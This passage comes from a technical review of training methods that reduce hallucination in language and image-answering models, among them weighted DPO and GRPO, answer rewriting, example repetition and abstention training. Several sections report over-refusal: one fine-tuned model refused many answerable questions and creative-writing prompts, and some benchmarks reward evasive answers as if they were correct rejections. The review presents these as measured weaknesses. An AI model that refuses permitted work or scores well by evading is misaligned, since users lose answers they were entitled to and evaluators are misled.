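| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

Each training set contained the same number of refusals, but the model learned to refuse only when the other answers stayed within its knowledge. This suggests that training on unfamiliar claims teaches a model to answer even when it doesn't know. Kaplan and colleagues rejected this as an explanation for forgetting, but both findings can be right, since one concerns people the model knows little about and the other concerns facts it used to get right. Answers with half of their claims unknown to the model did as much harm as answers with only unknown claims, so removing only some of the unknown claims may achieve little. The test covers one model and one dataset, and the training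 answers also differed somewhat in how many claims they contained.

The Recall Rewrite model's refusals were not very selective. When half the questions in a test were made unanswerable by swapping in things that don't exist, it refused 79% of the unanswerable questions and about 47% of the answerable ones. The model with ordinary fine-tuning refused 51% and 24%. The Recall Rewrite model also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, most of which asked for creative writing.

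Nobody has compared rewriting and weighting on the same data. Weighting needs only five short answers per question, but the model still learns the unfamiliar facts, though more weakly. Rewriting removes those facts but needs several calls to a strong model for every claim.

### Single tokens and popular falsehoods

Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, act on single tokens. They label each sentence of a training answer with a risk score that is high if its facts have little support. For tokens that state facts, they add a penalty to the usual loss:

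$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{SFT}}+\lambda\cdot\frac1{N}\sum_t\alpha_t\big(-\log(1-p_t)\big)$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability the model gives to the token in the training answer, $N$ is the number of factual tokens, and $\alpha_t$ grows with the risk. The ordinary loss pushes $p_t$ towards 1, but the penalty grows without limit as $p_t$ approaches 1. If $\alpha_t=0.5$ and $\lambda=0.1$, and the two terms are averaged over the same tokens, the total loss is lowest when $p_t$ is about 0.95. The model still learns the doubtful fact but doesn't become certain of it. The penalty applies only while the token is the model's top choice by a sufficient margin, so this weighting is partly dynamic.

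The average score on three factual tests rose by 0.5 points for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 2.8 for the 8-billion-parameter version and 1.4 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Two of the tests supply retrieved passages with each question, and the third checks whether an answer agrees with a given text, so the gains show better use of sources rather than better recall of facts.

Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PretrainRL*, try to teach the missing facts during continued pretraining. They argue that a model often gives a popular wrong answer because the right one is rare in its training text. When asked what Yungay is the capital of, one model ranked the right answer, Yungay Province, 29th among its 50 most likely answers. They collect the popular wrong answers for each type of question, then run DPO with the right answer as the chosen response and a popular wrong one as the rejected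 response. They also add the ordinary next-token loss on the right answer.

Accuracy on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure subjects, rose from 13% to 38% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The next-token loss alone gave 30%. DPO alone lowered accuracy to 10%, a case where penalising the false answer did not make the true one more likely. But the researchers trained on the PopQA questions themselves, so the figures show how well the model memorised those facts. The model's score on a broad knowledge exam barely changed, and its score on a set of reasoning tasks fell from 72% to 66%. The researchers did not test whether it forgot similar facts, which is the damage Kaplan and colleagues would expect.

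### Repeating examples at the cost of calibration

Repeating an example ten times has the same effect as giving it a weight of ten. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, used repetition to test a theorem that Kalai and Vempala proved in 2024. It is an earlier form of the result about birthdays that appear only once in the training text:

$$\text{hallucination rate}\;\ge\;\text{share of facts seen once}-\text{miscalibration}-\text{small terms}$$

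The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data is a good estimate of how often the same source would produce a fact that isn't in the data. If that share is 28%, a calibrated model has to give about 28% of its probability to statements it has never seen. Most of the unseen statements it writes will be false, as with birthdays it hasn't seen.

Miscalibration here again concerns how often the model produces certain statements, not its stated confidence. It is calculated by grouping statements that the model gives similar probabilities, comparing each statement's probability with the average true probability in its group, and taking half the sum of the gaps. A model that gives unseen statements too little probability is miscalibrated, but it also has fewer chances to make things up. If 28% of the facts appear once, the theorem's minimum hallucination rate is about 23% when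 miscalibration is 0.05 and 13% when it is 0.15.

This is only a lower limit, so extra miscalibration allows a lower hallucination rate but doesn't guarantee one. For example, a model that gave too much probability to false statements would be miscalibrated and hallucinate more. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether repetition helps.

Miao and Kearns fine-tuned four older models on invented biographies. In the main experiment, about 28% of the biographies appeared once. For the last third of training, they picked 5% of the examples at random and repeated each ten times, which raised their share of the training data from 5% to about a third. With T5-Small, the hallucination rate in freely written biographies fell by about 40%, while miscalibration rose and stayed high.

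The repetition did not increase the model's knowledge. When the researchers prompted it for a particular person's details, its accuracy stayed roughly where it had been before the repetition, whereas without repetition it kept improving. The biographies it wrote freely probably contained fewer errors because it wrote more often about the few hundred people whose biographies had been repeated. Miao and Kearns warn that a model may become inclined to bring up the repeated facts, which is little use to someone who asks about anyone else.

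The best time to repeat examples depended on the type of model. The two T5 models hallucinated less with repetition at the end of training, while repetition at the start made no lasting difference. The two GPT-2 models hallucinated 8% to 10% less with repetition at the start and more with repetition at the end. Repeating examples at both stages helped none of the four models. T5 has a separate component that processes the input in both directions before the model generates text, while GPT-2 processes all text from left to right. The researchers suggest that the two designs absorb a bias in the training data differently. They did not test this explanation, and two models of each type are too few to establish a rule. The Llama and Qwen models in the other experiments share GPT-2's left-to-right design, so the 8% to 10% is a better guide than the 40% to what repetition might do for them.

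## Weighting preference pairs and questions during training

Knowledge-weighted fine-tuning sets each example's weight once, based on what the pretrained model can already recall. In preference training and reinforcement learning, the formulas for DPO and GRPO weight the examples automatically, and these weights change as the model learns. Researchers who add their own weights are therefore adjusting existing ones. In experiments so far, mostly on models that answer questions about images, the choice of preference pairs has mattered more than these adjustments.

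### The weights already in DPO and GRPO

DPO weights each pair's gradient by $\sigma(-d)$, where the reward margin $d$ is $\beta$ times the gap between the two log-ratios. This weight is 0.98 at a margin of −4, 0.50 at 0 and 0.02 at +4, so pairs the model has already separated have almost no effect on training, and pairs with negative margins have the most.

A model can have a negative margin on a pair and still prefer the true answer, because the margin compares the model with its frozen reference copy. The margin starts at zero for every pair, even one where the false answer is a thousand times as likely as the true one. It becomes negative only if training on other pairs makes the false answer more likely relative to the true one than it was at the start.

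GRPO weights whole questions. Suppose the reward is 1 or 0 and a share $p$ of the $G$ sampled answers is right. Each right answer then has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. Adding these up gives the total push towards right answers, which equals the total push away from wrong ones:

$$G\,p\,\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}=G\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

When GRPO samples eight answers to a question, the advantages of the correct answers add up to 4 if half are right, 2.65 if one or seven are right, and 0 if all or none are. The model therefore learns nothing from a question it always gets wrong, whereas DPO gives the most weight to the preference pairs that the model ranks most wrongly. Even if the model has a 5% chance of answering a question correctly, all eight answers will be wrong about two thirds of the time.

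Groups whose answers all get the same reward also take up room in each training batch. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, deals with this through dynamic sampling, which discards every question whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong and keeps sampling other questions until the batch is full. This makes each update more informative, but it doesn't help the model with the discarded questions.

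DAPO filters groups by their number of right answers, so it would discard a group of six wrong answers and two abstentions. But under TruthRL's reward, training on that group would teach the model to abstain. Developers who reward abstention should therefore discard a group only if all its rewards are equal.

### Why another model's answers can leave an error in place

*Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) combines dynamic weights with a new way of choosing preference pairs. The researchers are not the group behind RLHF-V, though they reuse some of RLHF-V's prompts. They trained LLaVA-1.5, an open model that answers questions about images, and first asked why preference pairs work better when the answers come from the model itself.

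Part of their explanation is that DPO only rescales the reference model's probabilities. If the reference model would almost never write an answer, that answer can stay rare even after DPO greatly increases its probability. Answers written by people or by GPT-4 are often this unlikely under the reference model.

The rest of the argument concerns single words. Suppose an image shows two dogs, and the model has begun its answer with "The image shows". The table gives invented probabilities for the next word, then the result of one large training step towards each of two correct answers. As in the paper's proof, only the last layer of the network changes.

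| Next word | Before | After a step towards "a pair of dogs" | After a step towards "two dogs" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "three" (wrong) | 60% | 41% | 32% |
| "two" (right) | 30% | 28% | 59% |
| "a" (right) | 10% | 31% | 9% |

A person might write "a pair of dogs", but when the model answers correctly, it usually writes "two dogs". Training on the person's answer makes the wrong count, "three", less likely, but still more likely than "two". Training on the model's own correct answer immediately makes "two" more likely than "three".

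The paper also makes the stronger claim that the gap between the wrong word and any correct word outside the training answer never shrinks. The proof contains a sign error, and its equations imply that the gap shrinks, as it does in the example, from 30 points to 13. The argument depends only on the wrong word staying ahead of those other words, which it does if the steps are small enough. But further training would eventually put "a" ahead of "three", and the model would then give a correct answer in the person's wording.

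The proof also leaves out the rejected answer. DPO makes that answer less likely, and if the model wrote it, it probably contains the error the model makes most often. Yu and colleagues compared two sources of chosen answers, using the model's own answers as the rejected ones in both cases. With reference answers from existing datasets as the chosen answers, the 7-billion-parameter model hallucinated on 48% of the questions in MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions about images, compared with 34% when the chosen answers were its own. On-policy chosen answers clearly helped, but the reference answers also differed in style and length, so the comparison doesn't show that the proof explains the improvement.

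### Choosing answers without errors

The better of two on-policy answers may still contain errors, a problem that Gu and colleagues address with sentence masks. Yu and colleagues avoid it by requiring the chosen answer to be free of detected errors. They sample five answers to each question and use a classifier to estimate the probability that each contains a hallucination. They choose the answer with the lowest probability and reject the one with the highest. If all five probabilities fall on the same side of 50%, they discard the question.

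The classifier is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL model whose inputs are the image, the question, the reference answer and the answer to be judged. Its training labels came from DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, which based them on the reference answer and a list of objects in the image. The classifier matched DeepSeek-V3's labels on 90% of held-out examples, but those labels may be wrong.

Discarding questions whose two answers both contained errors or were both clean reduced the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench from 65% to 34%. Without this step, the training set was almost twice as large, but the model hallucinated more than the untrained model, whose rate was 61%. From the extra pairs, the model learned either to imitate errors or to avoid good answers.

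The labelling instructions count uninformative and uncertain answers as free of hallucination, so the classifier could favour evasive ones. The trained model does seem to give slightly less information, but the loss is small compared with the reduction in errors. On AMBER, a test of image descriptions, the share of descriptions with a hallucination fell from 34.7% to 13.6%, while the share of objects in the image that the model mentioned fell from 51.6% to 48.6%.

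### Giving more weight to near-ties

Yu and colleagues then weight the pairs by their current reward margins. They reason that the model can learn little more from a pair with a large positive margin, while a pair with a large negative margin may be mislabelled. Pairs with margins near zero should therefore be the most useful.

To turn this into a formula, they use the Rao-Kupper model, a 1967 model of paired comparisons that allows ties. The usual model behind DPO assumes that one of the two answers always wins. The Rao-Kupper model adds a parameter $\nu$ that sets how readily two similar answers tie, and the weight is the probability of a tie plus a constant:

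$$w(d)=\frac{\nu^2-1}{(1+\nu e^{d})(1+\nu e^{-d})}+\frac{2}{\nu+1}$$

With $\nu=1$, ties are impossible, the weight is always 1, and the loss is the same as DPO's. Yu and colleagues use $\nu=3$. The trainer recalculates $w$ throughout training and multiplies each pair's loss by it. The pair's influence on the model is then $w$ times the factor already in DPO:

| Reward margin | DPO's own factor | Added weight $w$ | Product |
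|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| +2 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| +4 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.01 |

The added weight is highest at a margin of zero, but its product with DPO's own weight peaks at about −1.5, so pairs the model gets moderately wrong have the most influence. The main difference from DPO is that the worst pairs have less relative influence. Under DPO, a pair at −4 has almost twice the influence of a pair at zero, but with the added weight it has only slightly more.

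The weights also have little effect until the margins become large. At a margin of 0.5, as in the earlier DPO example, $w$ is 0.98. With the $\beta$ of 0.1 used here, the log-ratios must differ by 40 to give a margin of 4.

The model was trained in two rounds. In the first, the chosen answers were reference answers from existing datasets. In the second, the model trained on its own answers, using the classifier and the weights. The table shows the effect of removing parts of the second round. Object HalBench counts how many of a model's detailed descriptions of 300 images mention objects that are not in the image.

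| Version of LLaVA-1.5-7B | MMHal-Bench: hallucination rate | Object HalBench: answers with an invented object |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61% | 55.0% |
| After the first round | 50% | 48.7% |
| After both rounds, full method | 30% | 12.3% |
| Without the added weights | 34% | 13.7% |
| Without the weights or on-policy chosen answers | 48% | 24.3% |
| Without the weights or discarding questions | 65% | 19.0% |

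The paper's main result is a drop in the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench from 61% to 30%, a relative reduction of 50.8%. The added weights account for four of those 31 percentage points. They prevented hallucinations in about four of 96 answers on MMHal-Bench and about four of 300 on Object HalBench, differences small enough that they could easily be due to chance. The setting $\nu=3$ was also chosen because it gave the best result on Object HalBench, which makes the gain on that test look slightly larger than it would on new images.

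For the 13-billion-parameter model, the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench fell from 52% to 25%, below the 28% of GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023. But GPT-4V scored higher on the benchmark's six-point scale (3.49 against 3.36), which also accounts for how informative the answers are. On AMBER, GPT-4V mentioned far more of the objects in the images (67.1% against 47.9%).

### Favouring hard pairs

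*DA-DPO* gives more weight to pairs whose answers are hard to tell apart. The researchers found that ordinary DPO quickly learns easy pairs, where the false answer is obviously wrong, and keeps widening their margins while learning little from subtler pairs. They argue that this overfitting also damages the model's general abilities.

They estimate difficulty before training, so their scores are static. CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image, scores the chosen and rejected answers. LLaVA-1.5 then scores both by the log-probability it gives them. If the chosen answer scores much higher, the pair is easy. After rescaling each of the two gaps to lie between 0 and 1, the researchers take a weighted average $g$ and multiply the pair's margin by $1+g$:

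$$\mathcal L_{\text{DA-DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(-(1+g)\cdot(-d)\big)=-\log\sigma\big((1+g)\,d\big)$$

The hardest pairs have a multiplier near 1 and the easiest a multiplier near 2. At the start of training, when the margin $d$ is 0, the easiest pairs therefore have about twice the influence of the hardest. But the loss on an easy pair flattens sooner as the margin grows. Once both kinds of pair reach a margin of about 0.9, the hard pair has more influence, and at a margin of 2 it has more than three times as much. The model therefore learns easy pairs quickly, after which they have little influence on training.

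LLaVA's score is a poor measure of difficulty when the answers differ in length. It adds up log-probabilities without dividing by the number of tokens, so a long chosen answer gets a low score and the pair looks hard even if the error in the rejected answer is obvious.

The researchers trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 180,000 pairs. With their method, 28.0% of the model's descriptions on AMBER contained a hallucination, compared with 35.7% after ordinary DPO and 36.4% before training. However, they used $\beta=0.2$ for their method and $\beta=0.1$ for DPO. With $\beta=0.2$, DPO's rate was 30.0%. Since their method multiplies $\beta$ by about 1.5 on average, a fairer comparison might be DPO with $\beta=0.3$, which had a rate of 29.4%. Most of the 7.7-point difference therefore seems to come from a larger $\beta$, and only one or two points from treating pairs differently.

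The benefit for general ability is more convincing. On SEED-Bench, a multiple-choice test about images, the model scored 66.1% before DPO, and ordinary DPO lowered this to between 48% and 58%, depending on $\beta$. With the difficulty scores and $\beta=0.2$, the model scored 64.8%. Deleting the easiest 10%, 25% or 50% of the pairs didn't work as well, perhaps because some easy pairs are still useful.

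### Favouring severe errors

*Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) weights errors by severity. An invented object changes a reader's picture of a scene more than a wrong colour does, yet DPO treats both alike. In the paper's method, HSA-DPO, a detection model trained on labels from GPT-4 and GPT-4V scores the hallucination in each sentence: 0 for none, 1 for minor, 2 for moderate and 3 for major. A second model rewrites the answer to remove the errors, and the rewrite becomes the chosen answer and the original the rejected one.

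The average severity over the sentences of the rejected answer, $S$, then multiplies that answer's log-ratio:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{HSA-DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-S\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Averaging keeps long answers from receiving large penalties just because they have more sentences, but it also gives a serious error less weight in a long answer. If one sentence in ten contains an invented object, $S$ is 0.3, and the push against the rejected answer is weaker than in ordinary DPO. The same error in a two-sentence answer gives an $S$ of 1.5.

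The formula has another side effect when a rewritten answer shares much of its wording with the original. In DPO, the shared wording roughly cancels out, but here it counts once in favour and $S$ times against. Training therefore tends to make the shared text more likely when $S$ is below 1 and less likely when $S$ is above 1, even though it is mostly correct. A weight on the whole loss, like the one Yu and colleagues use, doesn't have this problem.

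Xiao and colleagues report that HSA-DPO lowered the hallucination rate on AMBER by 36.1% and the share of answers with invented objects on Object HalBench by 76.3%. Both figures compare the model before and after training, so they combine the effects of the rewritten pairs and the severity scores. The reduction was smaller for question answering in the comparison by Yu and colleagues, where HSA-DPO lowered LLaVA-1.5-13B's hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench from 52% to 48%.

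### A hard pair may be mislabelled

The rules for hard pairs conflict. *DA-DPO* gives them more weight because the model has the most to learn from them, whereas Yu and colleagues give pairs with very negative margins less weight because their labels may be wrong. The better rule depends on how many labels are wrong and how much the model has already learned.

Suppose the model's margins favour the better answer in 90% of pairs, whether or not the labels are right, and 10% of pairs are mislabelled. Then the model is wrong and the label is right in 9% of all pairs, and the model is right and the label is wrong in another 9%. Both groups have negative margins, so half of the apparently hard pairs would teach the model to favour the worse answer. The table gives this share for other cases.

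| Labels that are wrong | Margins favour the better answer in 90% of pairs | Margins favour the better answer in 98% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16% | 50% |
| 10% | 50% | 84% |

When few labels are wrong, most pairs that are hard early in training are worth learning. As the model learns the correctly labelled ones, mislabelled pairs make up a growing share of those that are still hard. A dynamic rule can then reduce the influence of hard pairs, but a difficulty score fixed before training can't adjust to this change.

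An experiment in *DA-DPO* suggests that the problem is real. *DA-DPO* divided its preference pairs into four equal groups by difficulty and trained a separate model on each with ordinary DPO. With groups based on LLaVA's scores, the model trained on the hardest pairs hallucinated most on AMBER (35.4%), and the one trained on the second-easiest group least (30.5%). The paper attributes this to noisy pairs, including some whose rejected answer was correct. With groups based on CLIP's scores, however, the model trained on the hardest pairs had the lowest rate of invented objects on Object HalBench (41.3%, compared with 52.7% for the easiest). The results therefore depend on how difficulty is defined as well as on the labels.

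Better labels could make these weights less important. Yu and colleagues keep only questions with both a clean and a faulty answer, then take the answers the classifier is most confident about. This probably removes many mislabelled pairs before training starts, which may be one reason their weights added so little. Neither they nor the DA-DPO paper varied the share of wrong labels, which would be the most direct test of when each rule works.

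GRPO is also vulnerable to wrong labels on hard questions. If all eight answers in a group are wrong but the verifier accepts one, that answer gets the largest advantage possible for a group of that size with a binary reward. Without the verifier's mistake, the group would have had no effect.

### Favouring clear contrasts

Weights can also change how readily a model rejects a question's false premise. *When Prompts Override Vision* (Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues, 2026) studied questions that assume something false about an image, such as "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?" when the batter has no cap. Before training, LLaVA-1.5-7B rejected the false premise only 6% of the time, although it usually identified which objects were present when asked directly.

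The researchers trained the model on 20,000 preference pairs, with and without weights. GPT-5-mini compared the meanings of the two answers in each pair and assigned a weight of 1 if they meant nearly the same thing, 2 if they mentioned the same objects but differed in the details, and 3 if one mentioned an object that the other didn't. The researchers then divided each weight by the average for its question type, so that no type gained influence overall.

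The table shows the results on HalluScope, a benchmark introduced in the same paper. "Likely absent objects" are missing from the image but often appear in similar scenes, such as a chair near a table.

| Model and training | Present objects recognised | Unrelated absent objects denied | Likely absent objects denied | False premises rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, before | 94.9% | 89.2% | 58.5% | 5.9% |
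| Equal weights | 87.4% | 94.0% | 76.5% | 83.5% |
| Contrast weights | 84.3% | 95.2% | 81.3% | 84.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, before | 93.3% | 96.6% | 85.3% | 58.0% |
| Equal weights | 93.4% | 96.1% | 83.3% | 80.4% |
| Contrast weights | 92.0% | 96.4% | 84.8% | 82.8% |

Nearly all of LLaVA's improvement on false premises came from the preference pairs. The contrast weights added 1.1 points, but they also lowered its accuracy on objects that were present by 3.1 points. Its average accuracy on present and absent objects, counting both equally, is 86.3% with either set of weights. The contrast weights therefore made LLaVA answer "no" more often without making it better at telling present objects from absent ones.

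For Qwen2-VL, the weighted and unweighted versions also used different batch sizes and trained different numbers of parameters, so the weights may not explain the differences between them. The weighted and unweighted versions of LLaVA used the same settings.

Khayatan and colleagues also traced the source of the tendency to say "no" by training separate versions of LLaVA on 9,000 pairs with a score of 2, 9,000 pairs with a score of 3, and an equal mixture of the two.

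| Training pairs | Present objects recognised | Likely absent objects denied | False premises rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 2 only | 88.4% | 74.8% | 64.0% |
| Score 3 only | 74.7% | 89.0% | 81.1% |
| Half of each | 80.8% | 84.7% | 79.5% |

In many of the pairs with a score of 3, the chosen answer denies that an object is present. Weighting these pairs more heavily has the same effect as adding more "no" examples to the training data. Dividing by the average weight for each question type limits this effect but doesn't remove it, because questions about whether an object exists include both "yes" and "no" answers. Adjusting the weights separately for chosen answers that say an object is present and those that say it is absent would address the imbalance more directly, but Khayatan and colleagues didn't test this.

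Training also hurt performance on questions with true premises. On CP-Bench, a benchmark of questions with true and false premises, LLaVA accepted every true premise before training, but only 75.5% after training with equal weights and 72.4% with contrast weights. The judge for this benchmark counts a refusal to answer as rejecting the premise. The HalluScope judge likewise counts an ambiguous answer as a successful rejection, so a model can score well on false premises by giving evasive answers without detecting that the object is missing.

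## Whether these methods reduce errors or change expressed confidence

When a benchmark counts evasive answers as successes, a better score can mean that a model makes fewer errors or only that it gives fewer definite answers. A few studies separate these effects by testing whether training helps a model answer questions about facts that were not in the training data, whether filtering the answers works as well as training, and whether a model hedges more when it is less sure. For commercial models, the best evidence comes from tests that count wrong answers and abstentions separately.

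### Recovering facts the model already holds

Reasoning models often recall facts better than models from the same family that answer directly. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues, 2025) compared eight such pairs without access to documents or search. Some of the widest gaps appeared on MedConceptsQA, a multiple-choice test about the meaning of medical codes. DeepSeek-V3 got 54% right, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got 78%.

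The researchers then told both models to work through the code system before answering. For code 57.95, a model would first recall the chapter, then the group of codes, and finally the procedure. DeepSeek-V3's score rose to 72%, while DeepSeek-R1's rose by less, to 79%. Without this prompt, another model, Kimi-K2.5, missed 29% of the questions every time in three runs. With the prompt, that share fell to 6%. Because the prompt gave no facts about particular codes, the models must already have held many of the missing answers, or enough related knowledge to pick the right option from a list.

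These comparisons don't show that reinforcement learning caused the difference, because developers combine several post-training steps and don't publish the full recipes. The researchers therefore ran a controlled experiment on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using questions from PopQA that it had answered wrongly three times in a row. They trained it on 731 questions about rare facts, where the subject and the answer never appeared near each other in Dolma, a large public collection of text. They tested it on 208 questions about common facts, where the two appeared together more than 100 times. The training questions were about directors, screenwriters, producers, authors and genres, while the test questions were mostly about composers, parents and capitals.

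| Training method | Answers the model learns from | Test questions right, out of 208 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Reference answers | 2 |
| Imitating its own right answers | Sampled once, before training | 5 |
| Imitating its own right answers | Sampled again throughout training | 20 |
| GRPO | Sampled once, before training | 7 |
| GRPO | Sampled again after each pass | 16 |
| GRPO | Sampled again before each update | 21 |

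Training on reference answers barely helped, whereas GRPO with answers newly sampled from the model recovered 10% of the test facts. Repeatedly training the model on its own correct answers worked about as well, so penalising wrong answers seems to have added little. Most of the improvement came from the fresh on-policy data. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, GRPO recovered 7% of the test facts and supervised fine-tuning recovered 0.6%.

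The model can't have learned the test answers during this training, because the training data contained neither the facts nor the kinds of question tested. It is less certain that the model had learned those facts earlier. The researchers infer this from Dolma, but Qwen3's own pretraining data isn't public. Asking each question hundreds of times before training would be a more direct check. If the right answer appeared in a few samples, training would only have made an answer the model could already produce more likely.

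Another useful control would be a second test set of facts that never appear in the pretraining text. If accuracy rose as much on those, the model would be guessing better rather than recalling more. Guessing is easiest when there are few plausible answers, but only 17 of the 208 test questions asked for a religion, a sport or a country. The scoring rule is a bigger worry because, during training, a response got full credit if an accepted answer appeared anywhere in it, which also rewards a model for listing several candidates.

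The experiment is still some of the best evidence that post-training can turn wrong answers into right ones without supplying the facts. The effect is small, since about 90% of the test questions remained unanswered or wrong. Because the researchers chose only questions the model had missed, the test can't show how many right answers the model lost elsewhere. Better recall can also come with new errors. In Atmakuru and Goyal's experiments, models became more accurate on new questions while memorizing false statements from their own reasoning.

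### Training the model or filtering its answers

To get fewer wrong answers, a developer can retrain the model or add a separate component that checks each answer and replaces doubtful ones with "I don't know". In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on Qwen3-14B, which answered short factual questions from memory.

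Both approaches had to meet a required confidence $t$. The researchers used He and colleagues' score, which gives $1-t$ for a right answer, $-t$ for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. The researchers tested targets of 65% and 85% on 2,000 questions from TriviaQA and 500 from NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions without documents.

The basic filter prompts the original model to say whether its own answer is true and compares the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next token. The researchers fitted a curve to 500 other TriviaQA questions to convert this comparison into a probability that the answer is right. The filter shows the answer only if that probability exceeds the target.

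The learned selector works the same way, except that the checking model has extra training. The researchers sampled four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions and fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3-14B to predict which ones matched the reference answers. The filter and the selector judge the same answers, and neither can correct a wrong one. Like the "I don't know" token in knowledge-weighted fine-tuning, they only indicate which answers to trust and which to doubt.

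For reinforcement learning, the researchers put the target in the prompt and used the score as the reward. They trained four variants on targets of 60%, 75% and 90%. The first compared answers in groups of four and the second in groups of eight, and both paired each question with one target. The third also used groups of eight but paired each question with all three targets. The fourth used the same prompts as the third, but the researchers always calculated its reward using a target of 75%.

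| Method | TriviaQA: coverage / selective risk / score | NQ-Open: the same |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, target in prompt | 79.4% / 42.9% / −0.141 | 57.1% / 74.1% / −0.279 |
| RL, groups of four | 27.5% / 28.7% / −0.009 | 12.8% / 55.6% / −0.038 |
| RL, groups of eight | 31.0% / 25.7% / −0.001 | 12.5% / 54.1% / −0.036 |
| RL, all three targets | 27.6% / 22.1% / +0.009 | 10.0% / 48.5% / −0.023 |
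| RL, all three targets, fixed reward | 46.3% / 31.0% / −0.027 | 23.4% / 58.5% / −0.077 |
| Basic filter | 20.2% / 23.0% / +0.024 | 10.7% / 63.6% / −0.031 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% / 14.5% / +0.042 | 9.5% / 43.0% / −0.012 |
| Always abstaining | 0% / – / 0 | 0% / – / 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector raised average coverage across the two targets from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered average selective risk from 23.0% to 14.5%, compared with the basic filter rather than the plain model. The average exaggerates the gain in coverage because the basic filter showed only two of 2,000 answers at the 85% target, and almost any other method would have shown more. The comparison is fairer at the 65% target, where both methods showed about 40% of the answers and the selector lowered selective risk from 23.0% to 16.2%.

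The gain came from telling right answers from wrong ones more reliably. The probability that a random right answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one rose from 0.78 to 0.85. When the researchers used the same 8,000 labelled answers only to rescale the basic filter's scores, performance didn't improve.

No reinforcement learning variant reliably beat another. On average, variants with larger groups, varied targets or a reward that depended on the target did better, but each difference changed sign between training runs. All four variants scored much better than the original model with the target in its prompt. The best variant reduced wrong answers from about 34 to 6 per 100 questions, but it also reduced right answers from about 45 to 22. The selector did better on both counts, showing about 26 right answers and between 4 and 5 wrong ones.

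The target also had little effect on the trained models. Raising it from 65% to 85% reduced coverage by only about two percentage points, whether or not the reward depended on the target. Research by He and colleagues traced a similar failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation, but that can't be the cause here because Terven and colleagues left the division out. They suggest the failure may instead occur because a group without any abstentions gives the model no signal about the penalty for wrong answers. This lack of signal also limits TruthRL's reward.

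The reinforcement-learning runs were too small for these results to refute larger studies. The researchers halved the training set to 504 questions to save time, while He and colleagues used 30,000. Each run made only 252 updates to a small set of added weights. The selector learned from four times as many questions, yet its three runs took 1.9 hours in total, compared with 23.7 hours for the twelve reinforcement-learning runs. The comparison is therefore most relevant to a developer with one small machine and a few thousand questions.

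The grading was also strict, counting an answer as right only if it matched an accepted wording. TruthRL's results suggest that such rules can push a model towards abstaining too often. In an audit of 150 responses, a reviewer assisted by ChatGPT found that 40 of those marked wrong were right. The sample was not random, so the audit doesn't give an overall error rate. Correcting those labels barely changed the selector's advantage on TriviaQA.

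The reward itself affected scores in an earlier phase of the project, which used a different training recipe. Qwen3-14B scored 0.167 higher on TriviaQA and 0.309 higher on NQ-Open when the reward penalized wrong answers than when it treated them the same as abstentions.

On NQ-Open, the selector scored worse than a system that always abstains. At the 65% target, only 54% of the answers it showed were right, and at 85% only 66%. It still ranked answers much better than the basic filter (0.79 against 0.65), but its probabilities were too high. The researchers had fitted them on TriviaQA and did not adjust them for the new questions, so refitting them on a few hundred labelled NQ-Open questions might fix much of the problem. Strict grading may also explain part of the low score, since correcting the labels raised it from −0.012 to −0.004, which is too close to zero to say whether answering or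 abstaining was better.

### Whether hedges track the model's own uncertainty

Better recall or filtering does not guarantee that a model's wording matches its confidence. Researchers test this by comparing how certain an answer sounds with how consistently the model gives it. If a model says "Obama was possibly born in 1961" and 19 of 20 further samples agree on the year, the hedge understates the model's confidence.

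Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, ran this comparison on 16 models and ten datasets. A language model rated how decisive each claim sounded, from 0 to 1, and checked the claim against 20 other answers to the same question. For an answer with $N$ claims, the faithfulness score is

$$F=1-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big|\text{decisiveness}_n-\text{consistency}_n\big|$$

The researchers average this score evenly over levels of consistency, so that a model can't do well just because it is usually sure.

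Faithfulness scores don't depend on whether answers are true, so a model that gives the same false answer 20 times without hedging gets a perfect score. A model can also score well above 0 without matching its expressed confidence to its consistency. If consistency is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a model that never hedges scores 0.5, one that hedges at random scores 0.67, and one that always expresses 50% confidence scores 0.75.

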